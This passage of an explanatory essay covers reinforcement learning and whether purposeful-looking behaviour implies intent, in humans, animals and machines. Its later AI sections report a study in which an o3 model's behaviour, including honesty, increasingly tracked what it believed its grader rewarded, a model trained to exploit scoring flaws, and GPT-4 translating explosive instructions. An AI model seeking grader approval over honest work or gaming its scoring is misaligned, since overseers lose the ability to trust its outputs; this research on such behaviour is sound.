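Quick, unreflective reactions may not always be model-free, and planning may not always require deliberate thought. Some argue that planning does require it because stress, or a second task that occupies memory, reduces model-based choice. Melnikoff and Kurdi (2025), in *Model-based algorithms shape automatic evaluative processing*, reply that automatic processes can fail under load too. For example, people usually can't help reading a colour word when they try to name the colour of its ink, but a memory task can remove this interference.

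A 2019 experiment by Benedek Kurdi, Gershman and Mahzarin Banaji had seemed to support the assumption more directly. People learned that choosing one invented group, such as the Niffians, led to one shape and then a gain of points, while choosing the other led to a different shape and a loss. They then saw that the shapes had swapped outcomes. Most could work out which group would now bring points, but their automatic preference did not change.

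The researchers measured that preference with the Implicit Association Test, in which people use two keys to sort names and words as fast as they can. Someone who prefers Niffians should be faster when Niffians share a key with good words than when Niffians share a key with bad words.

Melnikoff and Kurdi suspected that people had made a moral judgement that one group meant to help them and the other meant to harm them. A change in what the shapes did would give no reason to revise this judgement, so even a model-based preference would stay the same. They repeated the experiment with 751 people and added questions about the groups' morality and how warmly people felt towards them. People rated the first group as morally better, and neither these ratings nor their stated feelings changed after the swap. But the difference in moral ratings was tiny, and one of the researchers' statistical measures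 found almost no evidence for it. The experiment shows that the 2019 result has another possible explanation, but doesn't establish that this explanation is correct.

The second experiment, with 989 people, removed the social groups. Participants tried to fatten a scrawny piglet by choosing between pinecones and seeds as fuel for a machine. One fuel made the machine give food and the other made it give water, and only one of these made the piglet grow. After 20 rounds, a third of the design stayed as it was, and the researchers changed the task in two other conditions:

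- In one, the goal reversed, and the smallest piglet would win.
- In the other, the effects of food and water reversed.

In both conditions, participants watched ten examples of food or water and its result but did not see the fuels. A model-free learner would therefore have no experience from which to change its values for pinecones and seeds.

The third experiment, with 832 people, used the same game with a different automatic measure. A picture of a pinecone or a seed appeared for 75 milliseconds, followed by an abstract painting. Participants tried to ignore the first picture and judge whether the painting was pleasant, but feelings about the first picture tend to affect this judgement.

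| Preference for the fuel that was good at first | No change | Goal reversed | Effects of food and water reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 2, stated feelings | 24.56 | 8.88 | 5.77 |
| Experiment 2, speed of sorting | 0.38 | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| Experiment 3, stated feelings | 29.25 | 7.68 | 11.39 |
| Experiment 3, judgements of paintings | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

Automatic preferences shrank in both reversed conditions, and in the third experiment they almost disappeared. They shifted equally whether the goal changed or food and water swapped effects. This rules out an intermediate explanation, in which the learner stores forecasts of what each fuel leads to but not the steps between. Such a learner could adjust to the new goal but not to the swapped effects.

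Speed on the sorting test depends partly on deliberate control, so the researchers used a statistical model to separate automatic from deliberate influences. The reversals changed the automatic influence but had no significant effect on the deliberate one. The remaining preference in the second experiment could come from cached values, but the deliberate ratings did not reverse fully either.

People can thus have a quick, unreflective preference that takes account of which events lead to which outcomes, but they may not be planning automatically when they react. Melnikoff and Kurdi point to Sutton's Dyna method, in which a learner uses its model to imagine experiences and then updates its cached values as if those experiences had happened. Suppose pinecones have a cached value of 1, and the learner discovers that they now lead to a result worth −1. With a learning rate of 0.5, one imagined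 run lowers the cached value to 0 and a second lowers it to −0.5. When the learner next sees a pinecone, it can react using the cached value alone.

The experiments do not test this explanation, but it would also apply to Adams and Dickinson's rats. A rat that replayed the sequence from lever to pellet after its illness could return to the box with a lower cached value for the lever. It would press less because it had learned what the lever does, even if it did not think about the pellets when it saw the lever again.

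## Purpose without explicit intent

A rat that keeps pressing a lever for food it would no longer eat seems to be working for the food. Some human behaviour may mislead observers in the same way.

Suppose a man with a bad back mentions it to a friend. She puts down her phone and tells him how sorry she is. Over the next few months he complains more and more, mostly when she is there, although his back is no worse. He hasn't noticed that the complaints bring sympathy, and when she suggests that he wants attention, he sincerely denies it.

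### What the friend might mean

Her suggestion could be true in one sense and false in another.

- The *function* of a behaviour is the effect that explains why it persists. If the man complains more because complaining has brought sympathy, then getting sympathy is a function of his complaints, as pumping blood is a function of the heart. A heart wants nothing.
- A *goal* is a result that the agent represents and wants. The man probably wants people to care about him, whether or not he connects this with his back.
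- Behaviour has an *apparent purpose* if it reliably brings about a result and adjusts to obstacles, so that an observer would describe it as aimed at the result. The man's complaints fit this if he repeats them when the friend doesn't hear.
- *Explicit intent* requires more. The man must represent sympathy as a result, want it, and choose to complain for its sake.

Having a goal and achieving it is not enough for intent. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a well-known example from philosophy. Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. He is so nervous that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Louis wanted to kill his uncle and did, but he didn't run him over in order to kill him. Similarly, the man may want sympathy and get it by complaining, without complaining in order to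 get it.

His sincere denial is evidence against intent, but it isn't conclusive, because people may be able to act on knowledge they can't report.

### The argument

The case for purposive behaviour without intent has four steps:

1. Learning passes the worth of a distant result back to present cues and actions.
2. When the agent chooses, it consults only those present values.
3. A result can therefore shape behaviour even if the agent does not represent it.
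4. The appearance of purpose is therefore not enough to show intent.

Suppose the friend's sympathy is worth 1 and the discount factor γ is 0.9. At each pause in the conversation, the man either complains or talks about something else. If he complains, she turns towards him, and one step later she says something kind. After enough evenings, her turning towards him has a value of 1 and complaining has a value of 0.9. If both topics started at 0.3 and talking about something else stays there, then under the softmax rule complaining rises from 50% of pauses to 65%. The man has stored a value for complaining, which would be the same if she had given him chocolate that he liked as much as her sympathy.

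Stored values can also explain why he adjusts to obstacles. If the friend doesn't hear him, he is still in a situation where complaining has a high value, so he complains again. If his sister visits instead, the situation is similar enough to trigger the same behaviour. He will handle an obstacle well only if it resembles one he has met before.

The first step assumes that sympathy works as a reward, which some field evidence on approval supports. The man's complaining more can't be the only evidence, or the explanation would be circular. Learning may also record more than value, since dopamine helps rats learn which event follows which. So the man may have learned that complaints lead to sympathy. But intent requires that he also use this knowledge when choosing to complain.

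One learner that works this way, even a simple computer program, is enough to establish the conclusion. To show that this particular man lacks intent, the friend would need evidence that he makes his choices the same way.

### What would count as intent

In 1990 Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson proposed two criteria for calling an animal's action intentional. The action must depend on a belief that it causes the outcome and on a desire for that outcome. An experimenter can test the belief by changing what the action causes, and the desire by devaluing the outcome.

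An experiment that Wayne Hershberger published in 1986 shows that behaviour can look purposeful without depending on what it achieves. He gave chicks a food bowl that moved in the same direction as they did, but twice as fast. A chick that ran towards the food drove it away, while one that ran away from the food would soon have it at its side. The chicks mostly kept chasing the bowl.

The table applies similar tests to the man.

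| What happens | If he consults only stored values | If he complains to get sympathy |
|---|---|---|
| He hears that the friend mocks his complaints to others | He complains as usual when they next meet | He complains less to her at once |
| He learns that she will now be equally kind whatever he talks about | He complains as usual until he has experienced the change | He has no further need to complain |
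| He loses his voice | He does only what has worked before in similar situations | He may find a new way, such as leaving his painkillers where she will see them |
| She leaves the room | He stops, because the cue has gone | He stops, because nobody is listening |

The last row doesn't distinguish the two explanations, although it is the kind of observation that often makes people suspicious.

The other tests can mislead too. News of the mockery might make him unwilling to talk to her about anything, so an observer should check whether his complaints fall more than his other talk. He might also imagine the next conversation beforehand and so lower the stored value of complaining, as a rat might by replaying its experience. His choice would then reflect knowledge of the link even if he didn't think about sympathy at the time. If he keeps complaining, he may still intend something else, such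 as getting help with his shopping.

Heyes and Dickinson's criteria also provide an objection to the second step. Rats' lever pressing often passes both tests, so animals do not always choose by stored values alone. Automatic human preferences can also reflect knowledge of what leads to what. The step is true of only some choices. That is enough for the conclusion, but observers can't assume that the step is true of any given choice.

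### Does a stored value already contain a goal?

The philosopher Patrick Butlin argues that reinforcement learners are agents with goals. Reinforcement learning favours outputs for their effects on what the system encounters next, and the trained system uses these effects to do well over a whole episode. A system that learns only to label pictures doesn't do this, because its answers don't affect which picture comes next. On this view, the man's learning is organised around what his actions lead to, so it is wrong to describe sympathy as merely an outside influence on his behaviour.

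This is compatible with the third step, because a goal in Butlin's sense is closer to what the list above calls a function. Butlin distinguishes minimal agency from acting for reasons, which he attributes to systems that use a model of their environment to search ahead. A learner with only stored values has minimal agency but does not act for reasons.

The stored 0.9 represents how good things will be but not what they will be, so it doesn't represent sympathy, even though sympathy produced it. Chocolate could have produced the same number, and the number stays at 0.9 when he learns that the sympathy was false.

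In his 1975 essay "Why the Law of Effect Will Not Go Away", Daniel Dennett argued that psychology must eventually explain intelligence by processes that aren't intelligent, since otherwise the explanation assumes what it should explain. Keeping what works is one such process. It can also happen inside the head, when an animal tries out possible actions and discards the bad ones before it moves.

If Dennett is right, a mindless process must have produced even the most deliberate planner. The man's complaints could therefore be intentional even if trial and error produced them. Whether they are depends on what he learned. If he learned only to assign a value to complaining, he can complain without intent, but if he learned how his friend responds and uses that knowledge to choose what to do, he intends her response.

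### A formal definition

Ward and colleagues define intention in a way that researchers can apply to machines. An agent intends an outcome if some other action would be just as good for the agent were that outcome guaranteed. For example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire destroys Alice's car. Bob intends to get the money, because he would have no reason to start the fire if he were sure to get it anyway. But he would still start the fire if Alice's car were sure to burn anyway, so he doesn't intend to destroy the car.

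In a simplified form, let $\pi$ be what the agent does, $\hat\pi$ an alternative, $U$ the agent's utility and $Y$ the outcome. The agent intends $Y$ if, for some alternative,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[\,U_{Y_\pi}]$$

The right side is the expected utility of the alternative when $Y$ is held at the value that $\pi$ would have given it. $Y$ can be a set of outcomes, but no smaller set may pass the test. This condition excludes side effects. Sets are needed because a person can act for several reasons, none sufficient alone. Alice gives to charity to help people, to look good and to save tax, and would keep the money if she got only one of these benefits.

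Suppose complaining is worth 1 to the man because it brings sympathy, and other topics are worth 0.3. If he were going to get sympathy anyway, other topics would be worth 1.3 and he would choose them instead, so by this test he intends the sympathy. Suppose his complaints also make his friend gloomy. If she were going to be gloomy anyway, other topics would still be worth only 0.3 and he would still complain, so he doesn't intend to make her gloomy.

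This calculation assumes that he knows what his complaints do. The subjective version of the definition uses the agent's own beliefs, and Ward and colleagues prove that agents intend only outcomes they believe they can affect. If the man does not believe that his complaints bring sympathy, he does not intend the sympathy, so this version supports the argument for purpose without intent.

The behavioural version of the definition is easier to satisfy. An agent intends an outcome if fixing the outcome changes what the agent does. Ward and colleagues apply this to CoinRun, a video game in which other researchers had trained programs to collect a coin. In the standard version, the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level. A program trained on this version ran to the end even when the researchers put the coin directly in front of it, so it did not intend to get the coin. A program trained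 with coins in many places changed its route when the coin moved, and Ward and colleagues conclude that it did.

That second conclusion doesn't require the program to represent getting the coin as a result. It may have learned to move towards a coin whenever one is in view, as the chicks moved towards food. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that the behavioural version covers a very broad range of systems. They prove that it agrees with the subjective version if the agent chooses the best policy after every possible change to its environment, and changes policy only when the new one is strictly better. The proof doesn't cover a learner that relies on stored values, because such a learner keeps behaving as before when an outcome loses its worth, and so fails the first condition.

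The result of the behavioural test can also depend on how long the observer waits. Suppose the friend becomes equally kind whatever the man talks about. The next evening, the man still complains in 65% of pauses, so by this test he never intended to get sympathy. After many more evenings, the value of other topics rises to 0.3 + 0.9 = 1.2 and complaints fall to 43% of pauses, so by the same test he did. To separate intent from learning, the observer has to measure the complaints before the man learns from the friend's new behaviour.

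GPT-4 provides a clearer false positive. It translated instructions for making an explosive when a user asked, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Its behaviour changed when the user would know how to make the explosive anyway, so a naive application of the test implies that GPT-4 had intended the user to learn this. More likely, the added sentence made the request look more dangerous. Changing an outcome usually also changes what the agent perceives, and the agent may be reacting to that.

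### Unconscious optimisation

In 2020 Zack Davis argued on the forum LessWrong for a broader notion he called "algorithmic intent". If behaviour is systematically good at producing a result, something must have optimised it for that result, and Davis counts this as intent whether or not the person is conscious of it. A man who reliably complains when it will win him sympathy, and rarely when it won't, would have algorithmic intent even if he sincerely denies seeking sympathy.

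This is an objection to the fourth step, which treats a sufficiently well-adapted appearance as proof of intent. The optimising may have happened earlier and elsewhere. Natural selection, for example, has optimised the wing patterns of many moths for hiding from birds, and the moths intend nothing by it. Davis could reply that the man's learning, unlike the moths' evolution, happens in his own head, so the optimiser is part of him. That difference is real and may justify asking him to change, but it doesn't mean he makes his choices for the sake of sympathy.

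The choice of word affects what the friend will expect. If she thinks he has algorithmic intent, she will rightly expect the complaints to decline once they stop working. If she then assumes he has a plan, she may also expect that an explanation or a promise will stop them immediately, but a stored value changes only with experience, real or imagined.

The law has practical reasons for using a broad notion of intent. In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) argue that legal intent has always been more than a description of a state of mind. Courts use it to decide which acts have legal effect, who is to blame and who should bear a risk, and they routinely infer it from conduct or even treat it as present by a legal fiction. Gervais and Nay therefore think the law need not decide whether AI systems have minds before dealing with those that seem to act intentionally. The same approach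 might suit pricing programs that learn to keep prices high. But a court that treats a program as intending a result is allocating responsibility, which is a different task from finding out how the program chose.

### Addiction as a hard case

People with addictions can work hard and ingeniously to get a drug while sincerely saying they want to stop. Their behaviour looks purposeful, but they seem to reject its purpose.

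David Redish proposed a temporal-difference explanation in 2004. Cocaine and some other drugs raise dopamine directly, so a brain that uses dopamine as its error signal may register a positive error even when the drug is exactly as good as expected. Redish added a term $D$ for this effect. With the notation slightly simplified, the error is

$$\delta = \max\{\,r + \gamma V(s') - V(s) + D,\;\; D\,\}$$

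The second term keeps the error from falling below $D$, however well the learner predicts the drug, so the value keeps rising. The table gives the value of the state just before the drug when $r = 1$, $D = 0.5$, α = 0.5 and nothing follows the drug.

| Times taken | Ordinary reward of 1 | Drug, without the floor | Drug, with the floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 1.13 | 1.13 |
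| 3 | 0.88 | 1.31 | 1.38 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 1.50 | 3.13 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 1.50 | 25.63 |

Without the floor, the drug is just a larger reward, and its value settles at 1.5. The floor makes its value eventually exceed any fixed cost, which would explain why people keep using drugs as the harm increases. The value of the man's complaints doesn't grow this way, and it falls if his friend stops sympathising.

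The floor implies that drugs should escape blocking. If a drug always produces an error of at least 0.5, a new cue should gain value whenever it comes before the drug, even if an old cue already predicts the drug. In this example, the new cue should share in a correction of 0.25 on every trial.

Leigh Panlilio and colleagues tested whether blocking occurs with cocaine in 2007. They taught rats that one cue went with cocaine and then added a second cue. These rats learned less about the second cue than rats without the earlier training, so blocking occurred much as it does with food.

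This result is evidence against the floor, at least for cocaine under those conditions, but it leaves open whether the drug adds to the error in some other way. If $D$ simply makes the drug a larger reward, the value settles at 1.5, the error falls to zero, and blocking follows. But a value that settles no longer explains why no deterrent is strong enough. Many people with addictions do respond to deterrents and alternatives, and treatment programmes that offer modest payments for drug-free tests have had considerable success. That success would be hard to explain if the drug's value kept growing.

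Stored values alone also cannot easily explain the ingenuity of people seeking drugs. Someone who finds a dealer within a day of arriving in an unfamiliar city must be using knowledge of what leads to what. Lee Hogarth argued in 2020 that human addiction depends mainly on excessive goal-directed choice, particularly in people who take drugs to relieve distress, and that the evidence for habit is weak. Redish and two colleagues had already expanded the original account in 2008 to include faults in planning as well as in stored values.

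The two kinds of learning can also work together. A drug could inflate the value of an outcome, and the person could then plan how to get it. They would intend to get the drug, while a faulty learning signal would explain why they want it so much. Addiction is therefore a poor example of purpose without intent, although it may show that people can intend things for reasons they don't recognise or endorse.

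### Does the brain train people towards the wrong things?

Duncan Sabien's essay *Goodhart's Imperius*, which grew out of a class he taught around 2017, uses temporal-difference learning to explain how people come to work against their own aims. It combines the model with Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Sabien argues that the brain gives rewards for reaching things that have predicted success before, such as a "victory" screen that comes before juice in a monkey experiment. Because these proxies are imperfect, he says, the brain often reinforces the wrong behaviour.

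His main example is somebody who weighs himself every day to lose weight. High numbers on the scale hurt. Soon even a glance towards the scale produces a flash of discomfort, which discourages the glance because it comes immediately. Eventually he stops noticing the scale at all. Nobody intended this, and it defeats his purpose in buying the scale.

Sabien described a dopamine spike as a reward that the brain gives the monkey, and was puzzled that the spike moved from the juice to the screen. A commenter objected that midbrain dopamine signals a prediction error, which moves to the screen without any decision to reward a proxy. Sabien largely accepted the correction.

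Sabien describes the brain as an animal trainer that has a model of good behaviour and hands out pleasure and pain to produce it. This explains behaviour a person didn't intend by attributing intentions to their brain, whereas the temporal-difference error explains the same change in behaviour without a trainer.

Commenters also disputed how often proxies mislead people. One argued that people function fairly well, so most proxies must be adequate. Sabien replied that evolution leaves little margin for error, so even small changes in the environment can cause trouble. He gave a rough 12% chance that the brain trains people in this way, which he calculated by assigning 70% to each of his four claims, multiplying them together and halving the result. He said this treats the claims as independent, and the figure rests on his guesses rather than on data.

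John, Caldwell and colleagues (2023) argue in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* that whenever selection or incentives depend on an imperfect proxy for a goal, a pressure arises that tends to make the proxy worse. They find this pattern in neuroscience, economics and ecology, and add that the proxy often fails only partly.

In temporal-difference learning, the risk depends on whether the proxy is a learned cue or the reward signal itself. A learned cue loses value if reward stops following it, but the reward signal has no such check. If sweetness counts as reward because sweet foods were once nourishing, learning will make people better at finding sweet things whether or not those things nourish them. The man with the bad back has learned to complain because it brings sympathy, and complaining will lose its value if the sympathy stops. But if sympathy is itself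 a proxy for having reliable friends, he may go on winning it from new acquaintances while the old ones drift away.

The bathroom scale fits neither description well. Suppose each glance at it brings discomfort, counted as a reward of −1, and α = 0.5. The value of glancing falls from 0 to −0.5 after one glance and to −0.75 after two. If the man then stops looking, no pleasant surprise can correct the value, just as a diner who never tries the café next door can't learn that it is better. This explains the blind spot without Goodhart's law, because the learner only has to avoid the experience that would correct the value.

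### Motivated reasoning

Scott Alexander applies a similar idea to belief in *Motivated Reasoning As Mis-applied Reinforcement Learning* (2022). If somebody goes to Lion Country and lions maul them, the part of the brain that led them to go should become less influential. But recognising a lion also makes the day worse than expected, so if the visual system learned from reward in the same way, people would learn not to see lions. Alexander concludes that some brain regions learn from pleasure and pain, but that those dealing with what is true do not.

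Some actions are meant to find something out, such as turning to check whether a yellow blob is a lion. Another is opening a budgeting program to see whether one is behind on taxes, which many people dread and put off. Alexander suggests that the brain may handle unfamiliar tasks like these partly in regions that learn from reward. If thinking about taxes were shaped entirely by reinforcement, people could train themselves to believe that they had paid. If it were only 5% shaped by reinforcement, they might still learn not to check. The result would be motivated reasoning, the tendency to believe what is comfortable.

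Alexander marks this as speculation and asks readers for evidence. One difficulty is that temporal-difference learning can take delayed harm into account. Suppose one blob in ten is a lion, seeing it and fleeing gives a reward of −10, and failing to see it gives −100. Turning to look then gives −1 on average and not turning gives −10, so a learner with accurate values would turn. It would not learn from reward to be blind to lions, provided it survived its early encounters with them.

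Taxes are different because the harm comes so late. If checking brings a penalty of 10 today and not checking brings a penalty of 100 in a year, a discount factor of 0.99 per day reduces the later penalty to about 2.6. Because checking is an action, this steep discounting would be enough to make the learner avoid it, even if nothing in its brain confused truth with pleasure.

This simpler account is better at explaining why people avoid information than why they believe comforting things despite the evidence in front of them. Alexander's theory is meant to explain both, but it doesn't easily explain why people hold so many painful beliefs. Jealous partners and people who fear illness often search for bad news and believe it too readily. Reinforcement might explain why they search, if finding nothing brings relief, but not why they believe the worst so readily.

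The theory can explain why the man with the bad back hasn't noticed the link. Suspecting oneself of seeking attention is unpleasant, so he may turn away from the thought whenever it comes up. Reward would then have shaped his ignorance as well as his complaints, and Davis would presumably count the ignorance as intent for that reason. On the narrower definition, it is intent only if he avoids the thought in order to stay ignorant, which would require him to have some idea of what he would find.

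### Does reward become the aim?

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that learners trained by reinforcement don't generally come to aim at reward itself. Reward strengthens the computations that led to it. If a person eats pizza with friends, for example, reward will strengthen the thoughts that led to the meal, such as "the pizza shop is nearby". It can't strengthen a thought about reward unless the person was already having one.

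On this view, sympathy could give the man a keen interest in his health without making him want sympathy or any inner reward signal. Turner counts an agent as a reward optimizer only if it reliably chooses reward without the task over the task without reward. A robot rewarded for clearing up rubbish would not meet this definition if it kept clearing up instead of pressing its own reward button.

The main reply is that training by a simple method can produce a learner that does pursue reward. Gwern Branwen gives an example in answer to the forum question *When is reward ever the optimization target?* (2024). The same method trains two networks to choose between a left arm that gives a reward of 1 and a right arm that gives none. One network receives no input and learns to choose left. If the rewards are swapped after training ends, it keeps choosing left indefinitely. The other network has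 a memory, receives a record of past rewards, and trains on many such swaps. When the rewards are swapped after its training, it switches to the right arm after perhaps five unrewarded choices, even though its weights no longer change.

This refutes the claim that such training can never produce a reward-seeker, but Turner is still right on his basic point that an agent trained on reward is not by definition one that aims at reward. Olli Järviniemi, who reviewed his essay, defended this point but stressed that it is compatible with agents that do seek reward. Turner later acknowledged that he had left out the fact that language models read about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so thoughts about reward may come up during training and be strengthened.

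In a 2026 talk, de Font Reaulx suggested another relation between reward and aims, in which reward signals are evidence about what is valuable. Somebody who wants a donut may want it less after reading that it contains 600 calories, although no new reward has arrived. If people's values work like this, the man could use inference to revise how much he values complaining, rather than being bound by a stored value until he had new experience.

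Researchers have begun to test whether trained language models aim at reward. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) changed what a model believed about its grader, the program or model that scores its answers. They trained one copy on invented documents in which graders prefer one coding style and another authority, such as the user or the developer, prefers a different one. They trained a second copy on documents with these preferences swapped. If each copy uses the style it believes graders prefer more often than the other copy does, beliefs about the grader affect the models' behaviour.

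The researchers applied this method to successive versions of an OpenAI o3 model from a training run without safety training. The difference in the grader's favour tended to grow during reinforcement learning, while differences between other authorities stayed comparatively small. In later versions, even honesty depended more on what the model believed the grader would reward. To check the method, the researchers also used it on a model that Redwood Research had trained to exploit flaws in its scoring. On one style of code, the difference was 86 percentage points for this model and 33 for the same model without that training.

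This resembles Heyes and Dickinson's test of belief, because it changes only what the model takes to be rewarded and tests whether its behaviour changes. Such a change is better evidence of an aim than high scores, since a model with fixed responses could also score well. But Højmark and colleagues don't distinguish wanting the grader's approval for its own sake from wanting it as a means to something else. The documents might also have trained the models to associate graders directly with a style of code, although the comparison with other authorities makes this less likely.

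## Social behaviour learned from the responses of others

The man with the bad back can learn to complain from his friend's kindness only if that kindness works as a reward. Another person's response could enter the temporal-difference error, $\delta = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$, as $r$ if it is a reward in itself, or through $V(s')$, the value of the situation it creates, if it predicts some other reward.

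Suppose a baby who expects no reward babbles, her father smiles, and a moment later he picks her up. Let γ = 1. If smiles are inborn rewards worth 1, then $r$ = 1 when he smiles and, leaving aside the hug, the error is 1. If smiles are worth nothing in themselves but she has learned that a hug worth 1 follows them, then $r$ = 0 and $V(s')$ = 1, so the error is again 1. In both cases, the positive error will make her babble more.

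The two accounts differ if the father keeps smiling but stops picking her up. If the smile is an inborn reward, its value stays the same. With a learning rate of 0.1, a learned value falls from 1 to 0.9 after one smile without a hug, and to about 0.35 after ten.

### Is approval an inborn reward?

Rigoli (2026), in *On the origin of the reward function*, counts social approval among the inborn rewards. His evidence is that very young children in every culture studied spontaneously help adults and seek closeness and shared attention. This is suggestive, but adults have already been bringing these children food and comfort for many months, so the children may have learned to value approval.

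The other account is based on that history. According to *The Role of Social Reinforcement in Norm Transmission and Cultural Evolution*, a philosophical paper from 2023, a caregiver's moods are closely related to what happens to the child. Contented caregivers bring food, touch and warmth, while angry ones make loud, unpleasant noises. A general learning mechanism could pick up these regularities, just as it learns that flames burn. The child would then value approval for its own sake without having inherited a preference for it.

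Animal experiments support the idea that an animal can come to want a learned cue for its own sake. Rigoli describes a 2005 study in which John Parkinson and colleagues taught rats that a visual cue came before sugar water, then put them off sugar water by following it with illness. The rats still pressed a lever that produced only the cue. Since they no longer wanted sugar water, they can't have wanted the cue as a means to get it.

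Robert Rescorla reported in 1980 that responses to a cue further removed from food depend even less on the food's value. His animals learned that one cue predicted food and that a second cue predicted the first. After he devalued the food, they stopped responding to the first cue but still responded to the second. Praise is many steps removed from milk, so by analogy an adult might keep wanting praise long after it stops bringing anything else. But Rescorla measured responses to the cues, and Rigoli notes that nobody has yet tested whether animals would still work to obtain the second cue.

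A cue may also gain value by signalling safety. If one cue signals a shock and another signals that no shock will come, animals prefer options that produce the safety cue. A parent's calm face could become rewarding in this way. However, researchers have not established whether the animals want the safety cue itself or only the safety.

The behaviourist B. F. Skinner thought that praise, money and good grades are especially powerful because people have encountered them alongside many different rewards. Rigoli finds "at best modest support" for this in experiments. He has suggested instead that a cue becomes more valuable if it predicts reward in many different settings, but this has not been systematically tested either.

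Children may also learn what to want by watching others. In a 2008 experiment, Douglas Greer and Jessica Singer-Dudek gave children aged three to five a plastic disc for each correct answer, but the discs did not improve their performance. After the children saw other children receive the discs, the discs did improve their performance. Rigoli considers this and similar studies the best evidence that people adopt each other's rewards, because nobody exchanged the discs for anything. However, the children may have taken the discs as a sign that the adults were pleased.

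The inborn and acquired accounts could each be right about different signals. Touch may be rewarding from birth, but people must have learned to value the number of likes on a post.

### Finches, mice and rats

Male zebra finches sing alone and when courting a female. In 2023 Andrea Roeser and colleagues recorded dopamine signals in males in both situations. The researchers sometimes distorted the sound of a bird's song as he sang, so that he seemed to have made a mistake. They also gave the males opportunities to get water.

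When a male songbird was alone, dopamine in Area X, a part of the striatum specialised for song, signalled errors in his singing, and water also produced a dopamine response. When he was courting a female, he sought water less, and his dopamine responses to both water and song errors shrank. Dopamine in Area X now responded to the female's calls when she timed them with his song.

In the formula, $r$ depended on what the bird was trying to do. A male practising alone got a signal about his own performance, while a courting male got one about the female's response. The recordings cannot show whether her calls are rewarding from birth.

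Courtship may also change the inputs to the dopamine neurons. *Social Modulation during Songbird Courtship Potentiates Midbrain Dopaminergic Neurons* (2008) reported that singing to a female strengthened excitatory connections onto these neurons, but singing alone did not. The researchers proposed that this might reinforce courtship singing. They warned that the encounters may have been more intense than those a wild bird would experience.

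Neither study tested whether a female's response teaches a male to sing, but Samantha Carouso-Peck and Michael Goldstein did in 2019, using young males that were still learning their song. Some males saw, just after they sang, a video of a female fluffing up her feathers. Other males saw the same video at times unrelated to their singing. The first group grew up to sing more accurate copies of the adult song they were learning. Since both groups saw the same female, the difference must come from the timing of her response. The experiment did not measure dopamine or fit a learning model.

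In 2022, Clément Solié and colleagues trained mice to press a lever for a short meeting with another mouse. They reported that dopamine neurons signalled a social prediction error, the difference between the social contact a mouse expected and what it got, and that this activity drove the mice's learning. This is the closest parallel to the experiments that used juice and food as rewards.

*Dopamine control of social novelty preference is constrained by an interpeduncular-tegmentum circuit* (2024) found that dopamine neurons became more active when a mouse met a stranger, and that the response declined as the stranger became familiar. The increase was smaller in females than in males. A prediction error would decline in the same way if the mice came to expect the company. But new objects and sounds can also trigger dopamine release that fades with familiarity, so meeting a stranger is a poor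 way to separate social reward from novelty.

In *Oxytocin signaling in the ventral tegmental area mediates social isolation-induced craving* (2025), adolescent mice that had lived alone for a week sought more contact with other mice. The value of company seems to depend on how recently an animal has had any, as the value of food depends on hunger. *Social reward outcompetes drug seeking dopaminergic ensembles to prevent relapse* (2026) reported that body contact between rats raised dopamine activity and dopamine release in the nucleus accumbens. Searching for cocaine also raised dopamine activity, but less in rats that had previously spent time with another rat.

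These recordings show that social contact engages the same dopamine system as food and drugs. But almost any theory in which social contact is rewarding would predict a rise in dopamine during it, so the rise isn't specific evidence for temporal-difference learning.

### Likes and posting

Social media platforms count and date each response a person gets, so researchers can study social reward in ordinary life. In 2021, Björn Lindström and colleagues analysed over a million posts by more than 4,000 people on several platforms. They asked whether people space their posts the way a learner would if it were rewarded with likes.

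The reasoning comes from a theory of how vigorously animals work, which Niv and others published in 2007. Waiting a short time between posts takes more effort, while waiting a long time means missing likes. If $\tau$ (tau) is the wait in days, $C$ the cost of effort and $\bar{R}$ the average number of likes per day, then in a simplified form

$$\text{total cost} = \frac{C}{\tau} + \bar{R}\,\tau \qquad\qquad \text{best wait} = \sqrt{C/\bar{R}}$$

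With $C = 4$ and one like a day, the best wait is two days. If likes become four times as frequent, the best wait falls to one day. The learner can adjust its wait gradually by comparing each outcome with the average, without knowing the formula.

Lindström and colleagues found that people's posting fitted this account in both general pattern and detail. However, likes and frequent posting can go together for other reasons. For example, someone on holiday may take more and better photographs. The researchers therefore ran an experiment with 176 people on an imitation platform, where they controlled how many likes each post received. People posted sooner when they received more likes.

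The model belongs to the same family as temporal-difference learning but is simpler. It learns how long to wait before repeating one kind of action, and has no chain of states along which value could spread. Its success is evidence that people learn from social reward, but not that they use bootstrapping.

In 2024, Ana da Silva Pinho and colleagues applied a similar model to Instagram users and found that adolescents were more sensitive to likes than adults were.

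### Likes and outrage

William Brady and colleagues studied what people post rather than how often. In 2021 they reported on 7,331 Twitter users and 12.7 million tweets, using software to identify tweets that expressed moral outrage. People who got more likes and shares for outrage on one day tended to express more of it on the next day they tweeted. The effect was small, and a doubling of feedback was associated with an increase in outrage of about 2% to 3%.

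Two experiments with 240 people in total tested whether feedback causes people to share more outraged posts. Participants chose which posts to share on a simulated platform. Those who received more approval for outraged posts came to choose them more often. The researchers tested for the effect of earlier feedback without fitting a temporal-difference model.

Besides responding to feedback, users matched the usual amount of outrage in their network. In ideologically extreme networks, where outrage was common, they were less sensitive to feedback. This suggests that likes carry information about the group as well as reward, since someone who can already see what the group approves of has less to learn from them.

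Users of these networks could have made each other angrier without intending to, although some may well have chosen to express outrage to win likes. The data on posting can't distinguish between these possibilities.

### Aversion to harm as a cached value

Fiery Cushman, a psychologist at Harvard, proposed in 2013 that the aversion most people feel to hurting others is partly a cached value, learned from how others respond. A child who hits another child sees tears and hears an angry adult. In his account, after enough such experiences, hitting has a negative value, which can affect a choice even when the person knows that hitting would do good.

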